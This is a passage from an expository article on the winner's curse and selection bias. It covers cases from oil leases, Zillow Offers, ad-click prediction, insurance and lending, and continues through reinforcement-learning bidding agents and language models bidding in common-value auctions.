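Experienced contractors also learn industry-specific ways of judging a job, which help them avoid making unrealistically low bids. Part of the cost differs between companies, so the lowest bidder may simply be able to do the work more cheaply. The laboratory auction removed all three protections.

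The executives' success at work was therefore poor evidence that they understood the selection discount, because their skill depended on familiar cues and on rules that the industry enforced. A contractor who moves to a market without those cues and rules may have to relearn how far to adjust a bid. The laboratory result also doesn't show that contractors overbid in their own trade.

### Coins on eBay

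Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *The Winner's Curse, Reserve Prices, and Endogenous Entry*, studied eBay auctions of collectible coins. Buyers couldn't inspect the coins, so they judged their condition from the seller's description and photographs. Because many bids arrived near the end, Bajari and Hortaçsu treated the auctions much like sealed-bid second-price auctions. In such an auction with private values, a bidder would have no reason to change their bid if another rival joined.

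Bajari and Hortaçsu estimated that bidders lowered their bids by about 3.2% for each additional rival they expected. A collector who would otherwise bid $50 would bid $1.60 less when expecting one more rival, or about $4.70 less when expecting three more.

The estimate comes from a model that assumes equilibrium bidding, so it shows how large the selection discount should be under that assumption, but it isn't independent evidence that collectors calculate the discount correctly. Unlike the oil studies, it also lacks a later record of what each item turned out to be worth.

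### Company takeovers

Company takeovers remain a disputed case. Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, argued that buyers often pay too much because of a selection effect. If a buyer values a company below its market price, it makes no offer, so the only errors that lead to a purchase are overestimates. Shareholders of the target company usually gain from a takeover, while the buyer's shareholders gain little or nothing.

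Competition could produce the same result without any mistake by the buyer. Boone and Mulherin (2008), in *Do Auctions Induce a Winner's Curse?*, used records of the bidding before takeovers became public. After accounting for why some companies attract more bidders than others, they found no significant link between competition and the buyer's return. Uncertainty about the target's value didn't reduce the return either.

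Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2018), in *Winning by Losing*, found evidence of overpayment by comparing the winners and losers of close takeover contests. Their shares had performed similarly before the contests, but the winners' shares did worse over the following three years. The losers' performance suggests how the winners would have fared without the purchase. But publicly contested takeovers are unusual, and poor management after the purchase could also have contributed to the winners' worse performance.

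### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that winning is bad news about an item's value, which researchers have measured directly in oil leases. The claim that oil companies generally ignored this doesn't hold up, although Texaco overbid badly and others seem to have paid too much on less contested tracts. Low industry returns and losses in crowded auctions are weak evidence of the winner's curse because sensible bidders can experience both. The contractors' laboratory losses are convincing evidence of how well their skill transfers to a new setting, but not of their profits at work. The eBay estimate is a useful measure of the discount if its assumptions hold. The takeover evidence doesn't yet support a general conclusion.

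## Firms that buy and price with predictive models

A company that values houses with a predictive model can test the model by comparing its estimates with later sale prices. A model can pass this test and still overvalue the houses the company buys, because the company tends to buy a house when its own estimate is higher than everybody else's.

Suppose two firms bid on many houses, each worth $300,000. Firm A's model is equally likely to be $10,000 too high or too low on any house, and Firm B's is equally likely to be $30,000 too high or too low. Their errors are independent, and each firm bids 5% below its estimate. Firm B wins every house it overvalues, and Firm A wins the rest.

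| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate, all houses | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Average estimate, houses it buys | $300,000 | $330,000 |
| Average price it pays | $285,000 | $313,500 |
| Average profit per house | $15,000 | −$13,500 |

Both models are right on average, but Firm B needs a selection discount of $30,000 and Firm A needs none. Firm A wins whenever Firm B's estimate is too low, so winning gives Firm A no information about its own error. A firm's discount should therefore depend on how accurate its model is compared with its rival's.

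Firm B could discover the problem by checking the resale prices of its own purchases, and then subtract $30,000 from every estimate. It would buy only a quarter of the houses, and its estimates for those would be exactly right. But Firm A's model, which hasn't changed, would now overvalue the houses Firm A buys by an average of $3,300. A correction based on past purchases can go out of date when a rival changes its model.

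### How Zillow Offers set its prices

Zillow runs a US property website known for the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought, repaired and resold homes. Investors sued Zillow, and an order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), summarises their description of how this worked. By their account, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and computer models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime.

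In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities (Zillow, 2021). An employee still inspected each home before the final offer, according to KVIA, and sellers paid an average fee of about 7.5%.

The Zestimate's median error was 7.26% for homes that weren't on the market and 2.65% for homes listed for sale, according to Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*). The asking price probably explains much of the difference, since the model can use it as evidence of what the seller and an agent think the home is worth. The model lacks this evidence when an owner asks for an offer before listing the home.

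Zillow also needed to predict prices three to six months ahead. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, the company said it had meant to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". It aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each home.

### What Zillow lost

Zillow missed this target in both directions. It made 5.76% per home in the second quarter of 2021, and by November it expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

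On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was roughly $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it did not yet own. Write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million.

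Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. He said the company's error rate was "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). He also cited a worker shortage, which delayed repairs and left the company holding homes for longer.

Random errors alone can't explain a loss of this size. Suppose the company's estimates had a median error of 7.26%, and the errors were normally distributed and independent of one another and of which homes it bought. Over 9,680 homes, they would almost cancel out, leaving an average error of about 0.1%. Something must have pushed most of the errors in the same direction.

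### Three possible causes of the overpayment

One possible explanation is a forecasting error that any buyer might have made. On its November earnings call, Zillow (2021) said that home prices had at first risen faster than it forecast. After a good first quarter, it decided to buy homes faster, and then price growth slowed sharply. A buyer who expects prices to rise 6% before resale and sees them rise only 1% will overpay by about 5% on every home, regardless of how it won them, so a selection discount wouldn't correct the error.

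Another is that homeowners had information the model lacked. An owner knows about a damp basement or noisy neighbours, and can turn down an offer that is too low. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it. If owners had known exactly what their homes were worth, and the 10% who accepted were those whose homes the model overvalued most, a median error of 7.26% would imply that Zillow overvalued the homes it bought by an average of 19%. The real average must have been much lower, because inspections caught some problems and many owners cared more about a quick sale than the last few thousand dollars. But even a third of that overvaluation would make a break-even business lose 6% per home.

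In the business teaching case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022) present adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. That alone does not explain the timing, because owners also knew their homes better than Zillow did in the second quarter, when the business made money. Rising prices may have hidden the problem, since a home that a buyer overvalues by 5% still sells at a profit if the market rises 8% before the sale. Adverse selection may also have become stronger as the market cooled, if owners noticed the change before the model's estimates reflected it.

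The investors suing Zillow allege a third cause, that managers deliberately raised offers above what the model and the pricing analysts recommended. According to their complaint, Zillow had been missing its home-buying targets and started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up with competitors. From about June to August 2021, it allegedly raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8%. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a later order in the same case, puts the alleged increases at up to 7% and adds that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow had told investors that its purchases grew because of better pricing models and strong demand. Neither order decided whether the allegations were true.

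Increases of that size could account for most of the expected loss without any winner's curse, because a manager who adds 6% to an offer knows the company is paying more than its model's recommended price. The manager could still be raising offers because of a misunderstanding of selection. A company that buys fewer homes than planned may conclude its offers are too low when its rivals are overpaying.

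Those rivals included Opendoor and Offerpad, which had entered the business a few years earlier. If their models were more accurate, Zillow would have been in the position of Firm B, but Zillow's filings don't show whose models were more accurate. Opendoor was still operating a year after the closure, when Zillow (2022) was preparing to launch a service for sellers in partnership with it, but survival is poor evidence of accurate pricing.

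Zillow could use its records to separate selection from the other two causes. Many of the owners who turned down its offers presumably sold to somebody else soon after. For each city and month, the company could compare the model's errors on those homes with the model's errors on the homes Zillow bought. A market slowdown would affect both groups equally, and using the model's original estimates would exclude any increases that managers added. If the model overvalued the homes Zillow bought by more than the others, that would be evidence of selection by owners or by rival buyers.

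The public evidence best supports the explanation that the company lost money because it misjudged the market, and made that mistake worse by choosing to buy faster. Adverse selection probably added to the losses, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

### Advertisements chosen by predicted clicks

In online advertising, a company can make a similar error when it chooses among its own options, before any rival bids. A demand-side platform, which bids for advertising slots on behalf of many advertisers, uses a model to predict how likely a user is to click on each ad. It then picks the ads with the highest predictions and bases its bids on those predictions.

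Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) point out in *Calibration Matters* that this choice produces the optimizer's curse even if the model is unbiased for every ad. In their example, the chosen ad's predicted click rate averages 55% when its true rate is 50%. If a click is worth $1, the platform will on average value the slot at 55 cents when it is worth 50.

The platform cannot reliably estimate the size of this error from past results, because it observes clicks only for ads it has shown. It has to choose from a much larger set, including many ads unlike any it has shown before.

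Fan and colleagues' correction relies on training the model twice, with different random numbers at the start. Where the two versions disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the size of their disagreements indicates how much of the variation in predictions is noise. The method then shrinks every prediction towards the average:

adjusted prediction = λ × prediction + (1 − λ) × average prediction

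where

λ = 1 − (variance due to noise) / (total variance of predictions)

If noise makes up a tenth of the variance, λ is 0.9. When the average predicted click rate is 10%, a prediction of 30% falls to 28%. The main version of the method applies the formula to the model's internal scores instead of the click rates, but Fan and colleagues report similar results either way. The order of the ads doesn't change, so the platform shows the same ads but estimates their value to be lower.

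They tested the method on 15 million records from a public Criteo advertising dataset, using a model that Meta had made public. Among the 2% of ads with the highest predictions, the uncorrected model predicted 3.23% more clicks than users made. The corrected model predicted 0.44% fewer, a difference within the margin of error of zero. Four standard calibration methods left an overprediction of 1.6% to 2.3% when used alone, and 0.9% to 1.6% when combined with the new correction.

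The test used recorded data, with no live auctions or rival bids, so it measured only the error that comes from choosing among the platform's own ads. A platform that then bids against others needs a selection discount as well. The correction can't detect errors that both versions of the model make because they learned from the same data.

### When advertisers pay their own bids

If a platform pays its own bid when it wins, it has to bid less than its estimate of the item's value to make a profit, even if its predictions are perfectly calibrated. It needs to know the payment rule to calculate how much less. A dispute over Amazon's advertising auctions is about whether advertisers knew that rule.

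The US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sued Amazon in August 2026, alleging that it described its ad auctions as a form of second-price auction while applying a "soft reserve", an extra pricing rule that could raise the winner's charge as far as its own bid. They say that after Amazon increased this surcharge in 2024, Sponsored Products advertisers paid their full bid close to 80% of the times they won and were charged. Amazon denies misleading advertisers and argues that advertisers and their automated tools can adjust bids by watching costs and returns.

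*Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions* (Gans, 2026) examines that argument without judging whether the allegations are true. Gans, an economist who previously consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters, finds that what advertisers can learn depends on what the platform reports to them.

For example, suppose an advertiser knows that a click is worth $10 to it, so it doesn't need to discount its bid for selection. The highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. In a true second-price auction, the advertiser bids $10, always wins and pays $5 on average. Suppose instead that a soft reserve makes the advertiser pay its full bid in 80% of the auctions it wins, chosen at random. If it still bids $10, it pays $9 on average and makes $1. Its best bid is now about $5.60, which wins 56% of the time and earns an average of $2.78 per auction.

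An advertiser that sees only its win rate and average charge can't discover this while it keeps bidding $10, because it would see the same figures in a true second-price auction where the best rival bid always fell between $8 and $10. It would have to bid lower to tell the difference. A bid of $5.60 would never win against those rivals, but would win more than half the time under the soft reserve. An advertiser that trusts Amazon's description has no reason to try a lower bid.

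Gans shows that some initial suspicion may not help much. An advertiser that bids for immediate profit and thinks a soft reserve is unlikely will lower its bid only slightly, which gives it little evidence. The minimum number of auctions it needs before it considers a soft reserve more likely than not is inversely proportional to its initial suspicion. An advertiser that starts with a 1% suspicion may need ten times as many auctions as one that starts at 10%.

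Advertisers would learn much faster if the platform told them, for each win, whether the charge equalled their bid. In a second-price auction the two should almost never be equal, since a rival would have to make exactly the same bid. If advertisers are alike apart from their values, then once they all understand the rule, they lower their bids until the soft reserve raises no more revenue than a second-price auction would. If only some adjust, slots can go to advertisers who value them less.

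A bidding agent that learns only from its profits might respond to either problem by lowering its bids, without distinguishing between them. Its owner can check for selection by comparing predicted and actual clicks on the slots the agent won, and for a hidden surcharge by comparing what the agent was charged with what it bid.

### Insurers and lenders with rival models

When insurers compete on price, the customer tends to go to the insurer that most underestimated the cost of claims. Suppose every driver has a 5% chance of making a $10,000 claim, so the average cost is $500 per driver. Each insurer's model is equally likely to estimate the chance at 4%, 5% or 6%, independently of the others. Every insurer adds 15% to its estimated cost, and every driver takes the cheapest policy.

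| Insurers | Winner's average estimate | Average profit per driver | Markup needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $456 | $24 | 10% |
| 5 | $414 | −$24 | 21% |
| 10 | $402 | −$38 | 24% |

The UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has simulated the winner's curse in insurance pricing. Its report also considers feedback loops and how much the market knows about the right price. A feedback loop could arise if insurers treat each other's prices as evidence of what a policy should cost, because one insurer's underestimate would then lower the others' prices.

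Pricing competitions let people test strategies for such a market. A research group at Imperial College London organised AIcrowd's *Insurance pricing game*, in which entrants' models competed for profit in a simulated insurance market. In the forum discussion *Uncertainty quantification type models*, one participant described expecting to do well by charging more for customers with unpredictable claims. The participant charged 1.15 times the expected claim plus 1% of the claim's standard deviation. The results were poor, though the participant also had no model for spotting large claims at the time.

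The formula wouldn't reliably correct for the winner's curse in any case, because it measures how much claims vary, while the selection discount depends on how far the insurer's estimate of the chance of a claim might be wrong. In the example of the drivers, the standard deviation of a claim is about $2,180, and it would be the same if every insurer knew that the chance was exactly 5%. An insurer could get a better idea of how wrong its estimate might be by training several versions of its model and comparing their estimates, as Fan and colleagues did with predicted clicks.

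A single competition can also reward luck, since one large claim may decide the result. After a motor insurance game in 2022, de Oyarbide, an actuary at addactis, simulated the claims many times to see how each team's prices would have performed on average. One team had the highest expected profit, and its profit also varied the least. Expected profit is a better measure of pricing skill than the profit from a single set of claims, but it doesn't show how much of the team's success came from avoiding customers whom its model had underpriced.

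A lender can also face adverse selection when it lends to people other lenders have rejected. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. Two banks have equally good credit models, which each approve 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, with independent errors. If Bank B were the only lender, it would approve 760 people, and 5% of them would default. But if Bank A charged slightly less, everyone it approved would borrow from it, and Bank B would lend only to people Bank A had rejected. Bank B would then have 104 borrowers, and 31% of them would default.

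Bank B's model is as accurate as before, and a test on all 1,000 applicants would still show a 5% default rate among those it approved. The damage occurs because the two models' errors are independent. If both banks used the same model and data, Bank B would reject everyone Bank A had rejected, so it would make no loans and have no defaults.

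## Bidding agents trained by trial and error

House buyers, insurers and lenders that use predictive models usually have a model predict what something will be worth or cost, then apply a separate rule to turn the prediction into a price. A developer can instead train an agent to choose its bids directly, by having it bid many times and using its profit as the reward. Such an agent can learn to subtract the right selection discount without any beliefs about its rivals.

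### What each kind of agent learns from

Developers typically train a value model to keep its errors small across all the items in its data. If the data include every item sold, regardless of who bought it, the model learns the average value of items with a given signal, E[V | x]. This training doesn't account for who wins, so the developer who writes the bidding rule has to work out the selection discount separately.

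An agent trained on profit in a first-price auction receives V − b when it wins with a bid of b, and nothing when it loses. Its average reward for bidding b on a signal of x is therefore

P(win | x, b) × (E[V | x, win with b] − b)

where P stands for probability. The expected value in this formula covers only the auctions the agent wins, so it already includes the bad news that winning brings. Items the agent loses don't affect its reward, whatever they turn out to be worth. The rivals' information influences the agent only by determining which auctions it wins.

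### From a raw estimate to the equilibrium bid

Suppose four agents bid in first-price auctions. Each signal is equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 of the true value. The agents start by bidding their full signals, so the winner loses 12 on average. Each agent then tries slightly lower bids and compares the profits. The table shows roughly how an agent's average profit per auction changes if it subtracts one more from its signal than the others.

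| Amount all four subtract | Winner's average profit | Effect of paying less | Effect of winning less often | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 10 | −2 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 12 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 20 | 8 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

At first, a lower bid helps in two ways, because the agent pays less when it wins and avoids some purchases that would have lost money. Once all four agents subtract 12, the selection discount, the winner breaks even. But each agent can still gain by subtracting more, so bids fall until they reach the equilibrium of x − 20. The agents never learn how the 20 divides between the selection discount and the strategic markdown.

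If each agent changes the amount it subtracts by ten times the total effect after every round of trials, the amount rises from 0 to 5, then to 8.8, 11.6 and 13.7. The agents stop losing money after four adjustments, and after ten they subtract 18.9.

### Neural bidders that train against each other

In *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues (2021) trained agents to bid in simulated auctions. Each agent was a small neural network that took a signal as input and produced a bid. The agents played against each other and learned only from their profits.

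The usual way to train a neural network, which is to follow the effect of tiny changes, would push every bid to zero. This is because, in any single auction, slightly raising a winning bid only increases the price, and slightly raising a losing bid almost never changes the result. Bichler and colleagues instead made 64 slightly altered copies of each network, measured their average profits over a large batch of auctions, and moved the network towards the copies that earned more.

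One test was a second-price auction with three bidders and a common value between 0 and 1. Each signal was equally likely to be anything from zero to twice the value, and bidders learned the value only if they won. The equilibrium bid for a signal x is 2x/(2 + x), so a bidder with a signal of 1.5 should bid 0.86. The networks began training with bids close to their signals, so at that signal they bid about 1.5, more than the item could be worth. After training, the typical difference between the learned and equilibrium bids was 0.009.

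Bichler and colleagues also trained ten bidders in a common-value auction for which they had no formula to check the results against. They estimated that each bidder earned about 7% less than it could have against the same rivals. That estimate varied a lot between runs, partly because bidders in such auctions make almost no profit.

*Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) describes a later method that replaces the networks with a grid of possible signals and bids. If the learning converges, it converges to an equilibrium of the simplified game.

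In *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat (2024) trained bidding agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how much an agent's behaviour changes in each update. Rawat repeated the three-bidder auction and added a first-price auction for an item worth the average of two bidders' signals, where the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the signal. The results are weaker evidence because Rawat shows them only as graphs, without error figures. Rawat also notes that learning can still break down as agents experiment less.

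### Q-learning bidders

Q-learning is a simpler method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of what each possible bid earns, updates it whenever it uses that bid, and increasingly chooses the bid with the highest estimate. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Q-learning is certain to find the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment, but there is no such guarantee when several agents learn at once.

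In principle, an agent that kept separate estimates for each signal could learn a selection discount this way. There seems to be no published test of Q-learning in a common-value auction, because the existing experiments tell bidders what the item is worth to them.

Those experiments do show that learned bids can be low for other reasons. In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), every bidder values the item at 1, and with more than two bidders the only equilibrium bid is 0.95. Identical Q-learning agents could get stuck at lower bids, depending on their starting estimates. They bid more when they faced more rivals or rivals that used a different learning method. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21.3% of average revenue, 28 times the effect of changing the auction format.

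Low bids from Q-learning agents in a common-value auction would therefore be weak evidence that they had learned the selection discount. A researcher could check by retraining the agents with the same settings but a known value, since any shading that remained would have another cause.

### Takeover auctions and how much to investigate

In *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, Naboulsi (2026) used PPO and a close variant to train bidders for company takeovers. Two buyers make sealed first-price bids for a company worth the same unknown amount to both. In the hardest version, each buyer has eight noisy signals with about 1.7 million possible combinations, which makes the auction too large for exact methods to solve.

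To test the trained bidders, Naboulsi froze their strategies and trained new opponents to exploit them. The opponents gained nothing against the trained bidders, compared with 0.999 against random bidding and 0.071 against a bidder that combined its signals correctly but ignored what winning implies. The test can miss small weaknesses, though. In a version with three signals, it measured a gain of 0.028 when the true figure was 0.05.

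The training also rewarded each buyer for its own profit minus its rival's, which differs from maximizing profit because a buyer also benefits when its rival overpays. The training didn't always work. PPO, with settings tuned on a smaller auction, missed its accuracy target in all three runs on a larger single-signal auction that exact methods could still solve.

Naboulsi then calculated how many signals a buyer should pay for, using exact equilibria in which each buyer maximises its own profit. Against a rival with one signal, a buyer makes 0.46 with one signal and 0.82 with five. It should buy five if they cost almost nothing, but only one if each costs more than about 0.14.

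A signal is worth less when the rival is also well informed. A buyer with five signals makes only 0.58 when its rival also has five. When both buyers choose how many signals to buy, they settle on two each at intermediate signal costs. A buyer that assumed its rival had only one signal would buy three or four.

The best number of signals fell as the cost rose in all seven versions Naboulsi checked, but the exact numbers depend on the small set of bids the buyers can choose from. That small set probably also explains why a buyer with a useless signal still made 0.30, when in theory it should make nothing.

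### When the training conditions don't hold

An agent can learn the discount from profit only if its reward reflects the item's true value. Suppose the four agents in the first-price example receive a reward based on their own estimates, x − b, whenever they win. They will learn to subtract only 10, as if the value were private. They will record a profit of 10 on every purchase, while the winner actually loses 2 on average. Offshore oil tracts pose a similar problem because they produce for many years before anyone knows their full value. Agents that bid to carry out tasks likewise need to measure what each task actually cost them.

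The agent also needs enough auctions, including some in which it loses money. If all four agents bid their full signals, one of them can be fairly sure after about 17 auctions that it is losing money. Small mistakes are much harder to detect. Subtracting 18 when everyone else subtracts 20 costs only 0.05 per auction, and an agent would have to try each amount in about 70,000 auctions to notice the difference reliably.

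Bichler and colleagues trained their bidding agents on batches of 131,072 simulated auctions, typically for 1,000 rounds. By comparison, Mead and colleagues had only 1,223 oil leases to study. An oil company could learn from experience that it was overbidding badly, but not exactly how much to bid.

Simulation provides enough auctions, but the agent then depends on the simulator's world model. If the simulator assumes signals are within 10 of the true value when they are really within 20, the four agents will learn to subtract only 10 and lose money in real auctions.

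An agent also learns nothing useful about bids that never win. Bichler and colleagues started their networks close to truthful bidding partly because agents that never win can delay learning. In one of their auctions, four bidders competed for four identical items. No agent won all four during training, so none learned to bid for a fourth item, although each should have bid its full value for it.

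The correct amount to subtract also depends on the number of rivals. Agents trained in second-price auctions with three rivals should learn to subtract 10 from their signals. If eleven of these agents then meet in one auction, each has ten rivals and should subtract 16.4. Because they still subtract 10, the winner loses 3.3 on average, whereas it would make 3.0 if everyone bid correctly. An agent that used the formula could correct its bid at once, but the trained agents would first have to lose money again. If they adjusted at the same rate as in the first-price example, they would need three adjustments to become profitable.

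The mistake is harder to notice if only one agent moves and its ten new rivals already subtract 16.4. The agent wins a quarter of the auctions instead of one in eleven, but its extra purchases break even on average. It therefore has almost no profit incentive to change, even though its overbidding reduces its rivals' profits. In first-price auctions with the same kind of signals, the agent could move without retraining, because subtracting 20 is correct for any number of rivals.

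These figures come from theory. Bichler and colleagues, Rawat, and Naboulsi didn't move a trained bidder to an auction with a different number of rivals.

A change in the kind of rival can have a similar effect, as it did for the house buyer whose rival corrected its pricing model. *Learning Equilibria in Asymmetric Auction Games* (2023) notes that most real auction markets have several classes of bidders with different values and strategies. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) reports that neural bidders can also find equilibria in such auctions, but they have to train against those kinds of rivals.

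A language model can also receive its past results as feedback in a prompt, but unlike training, this doesn't change the model's parameters.

### When an agent's own purchases mislead it

An agent that predicts values and then bids can also learn by refitting its value model to the items it has bought. This can leave it with a wrong belief that its data keep confirming. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, studied people who overlook what other people's actions reveal and found that this mistake can make adverse selection worse.

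Suppose a buyer makes offers to owners whose lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each item is worth 30 more to the buyer than that price. The buyer knows how often owners accept each offer, but wrongly believes that an item's value is unrelated to the owner's price. The result depends on which items' values the buyer sees.

| Buyer | Offer | Average value of items bought | Average profit per offer |
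|---|---|---|---|
| Understands that value rises with the owner's price | 30 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Mistaken, but sees the value of every item | 40 | 50 | 4.0 |
| Mistaken, and sees only the items it buys | 20 | 40 | 4.0 |

A mistaken buyer that sees every item's value knows that the average is 80, so it offers 40 and overpays. This is fully cursed bidding. If it saw only its purchases, it would find that they were worth 50 on average and lower its offer to 25. The items it bought at that price would be worth even less, so it would keep lowering its offer until it settled at 20.

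When the buyer offers 20, it expects items to be worth 40, and the items it buys are worth 40 on average. It predicts that offering 30 would get it more items of the same quality but reduce its profit to 3. In fact, the extra items would be better and its profit would rise to 4.5.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014) study this kind of learning more generally in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. They prove that if agents with a wrong model settle into stable behaviour, they will hold the beliefs allowed by their model that best fit the data their behaviour produces. Further experiments may not correct the error. If the buyer occasionally offered 30, its model would average the better items with the rest. An agent trained on profit could discover the error by recording the profit from each offer separately.

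Correcting estimates by their average past error can also backfire. *Naive Calibration*, a preliminary paper by Antler and Bachi (2022), gives the example of an entrepreneur who can launch projects that cost 0.4 each. A project's return is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose her estimate of it is exactly right half the time and a random number from the same range otherwise.

If she launches every project with an estimate above 0.4, the estimates for those projects average 0.7, but the returns average only 0.6. She then subtracts 0.1 from all future estimates, so she launches only projects with an original estimate above 0.5. The average overestimate among these is larger, so she raises her threshold again and ends up requiring an estimate of 0.53.

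She should have been less strict from the start. A low estimate is often a random number, so a project with an estimate of 0.35 is worth launching. The best cutoff is 0.3. Her correction reduces her average profit per project considered from 0.120 to 0.109. The best possible average is 0.123.

Subtracting the average past error works better in the first-price example with four bidders, where the winner overestimates by 12 on average whatever its signal. An agent could therefore learn the correct selection discount from its own purchases. The entrepreneur needs to lower her high estimates and raise her low ones, which no single correction can do. Antler and Bachi find a similar problem in second-price auctions where bidders have noisy estimates of their own private values. Bidders who correct for past errors this way become more pessimistic as the number of bidders grows.

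People rarely correct fully for this kind of selection, even after a lot of practice. In *Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018), each subject voted with two computers for either a risky or a safe project in 100 rounds, and the majority decided. Subjects found out whether the risky project was good only if the group chose it. The computers tended to vote for good projects, so the risky projects that went ahead were better than average.

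Subjects could have avoided the bias by considering only the rounds in which their own vote decided the outcome. Almost none did so, though the median subject gave those rounds four to five times as much weight as the others. Because subjects cast the deciding vote in only about a third of rounds, the extra weight had little effect, and they still chose the risky project too often.

For a bidder, the most similar case is a narrow win, which shows what the bidder would have given up by bidding slightly less. An agent can give narrow wins more weight only if it learns the runner-up's bid.

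## Language models bidding for an item of unknown value

A language model can bid without being trained specifically for auctions if a developer describes the rules in a prompt and the model replies with a number. Its training data almost certainly included explanations of the winner's curse, but it still has to recognise that the auction calls for a selection discount and work out how large that should be.

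### GPT-4o against copies of itself

Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in the September 2026 version of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without a long reasoning stage. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and Llama-3-8B is a small open model. Each model bid only against copies of itself.

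The experiments tested whether language models can stand in for people in auction research, so the basic prompts gave no advice on strategy. Each bidder received the rules, its signal and an instruction to maximise its expected profit in a single auction. It wrote a plan of up to 100 words and then a bid. The published common-value prompt, for a second-price auction, calls the signal a "perceived value". It gives the ranges of the true value and the noise, and states that the item is worth the same to every bidder.

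Shah and colleagues measured how far each model deviated from the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage that they could compare across auctions.

| Auction | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 27.6% | under 1.4% |
| Second-price, private values | 8.7% | under 1.4% |
| First-price, common value | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 40.6% | 14.8% |

GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium in auctions with private values, where the equilibrium bids are textbook results. For example, when three bidders in a first-price auction have values spread evenly from zero, each should bid two thirds of its value. The model deviated far more from equilibrium when the item had a common value, though its figures come from only about 30 auctions.

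A breakdown by number of bidders covers only GPT-4o. In first-price auctions, its winners lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven, and the share of winners who made a profit fell from 24% to zero. In second-price auctions, winners made an average of 1.30 with four bidders but lost an average of 2.83 with seven.

All five models deviated more in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people do. This similarity is weak evidence that the models think like people. Even if bidders used the same rule in both formats, winners would do worse in the first-price auction, because they pay their own bid instead of the runner-up's.

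### What the losses measure

Shah and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's losses in their common-value auctions as the winner's curse. But they drew the item's value from 20 to 29 and added noise of up to 20 in either direction, so most signals gave no information about the value.

Suppose a bidder knows that an item's value lies between 20 and 29 and sees a signal of 35, which could be off by up to 20 in either direction. Every value in the known range is equally likely to produce that signal, so the bidder's best estimate is the middle of the range, 24.5. The same is true for every signal from 9 to 40, which covers more than three quarters of all signals. A signal of 45 is more useful because it rules out values below 25, which raises the estimate to 27.

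A bidder that used the range would never bid more than 29, even if it ignored what winning implies about the item's value. But GPT-4o lost an average of 5.55 with seven bidders, which implies an average price of about 30.

The table compares GPT-4o's average profit with that of a bidder that uses the range correctly, ignores what winning implies and bids its full estimate. Such a bidder would bid above 24.5 only when its signal was above 40. With four bidders, at least one signal is that high in just over a third of auctions. The table's last column shows what a bidder would earn if it ignored the range and always bid three quarters of its signal.

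| Bidders in a first-price auction | GPT-4o's winners | Uses the range, ignores what winning implies | Bids three quarters of its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| 5 | −4.40 | −0.7 | −3.9 |
| 6 | −5.46 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| 7 | −5.55 | −0.9 | −5.1 |

GPT-4o would therefore have avoided most of its loss if it had used the range it was given. In second-price auctions, a bidder that used the range but ignored what winning implies would lose only about 0.1 with four bidders and 0.3 with seven. GPT-4o did better than this with four bidders and much worse with seven. Bidding about 80% of its signal would produce roughly this pattern.

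The two mistakes overlap, so the loss can't be divided neatly between them. A bidder that ignored the range but subtracted the ordinary selection discount from its signal, 12 with four bidders or 15 with seven, would break even on average. GPT-4o didn't subtract that discount either. But a model that fails to combine its signal with the stated range makes a mistake that would matter even without rivals. An experimenter could separate the two mistakes by asking the model to estimate the value before it bids.

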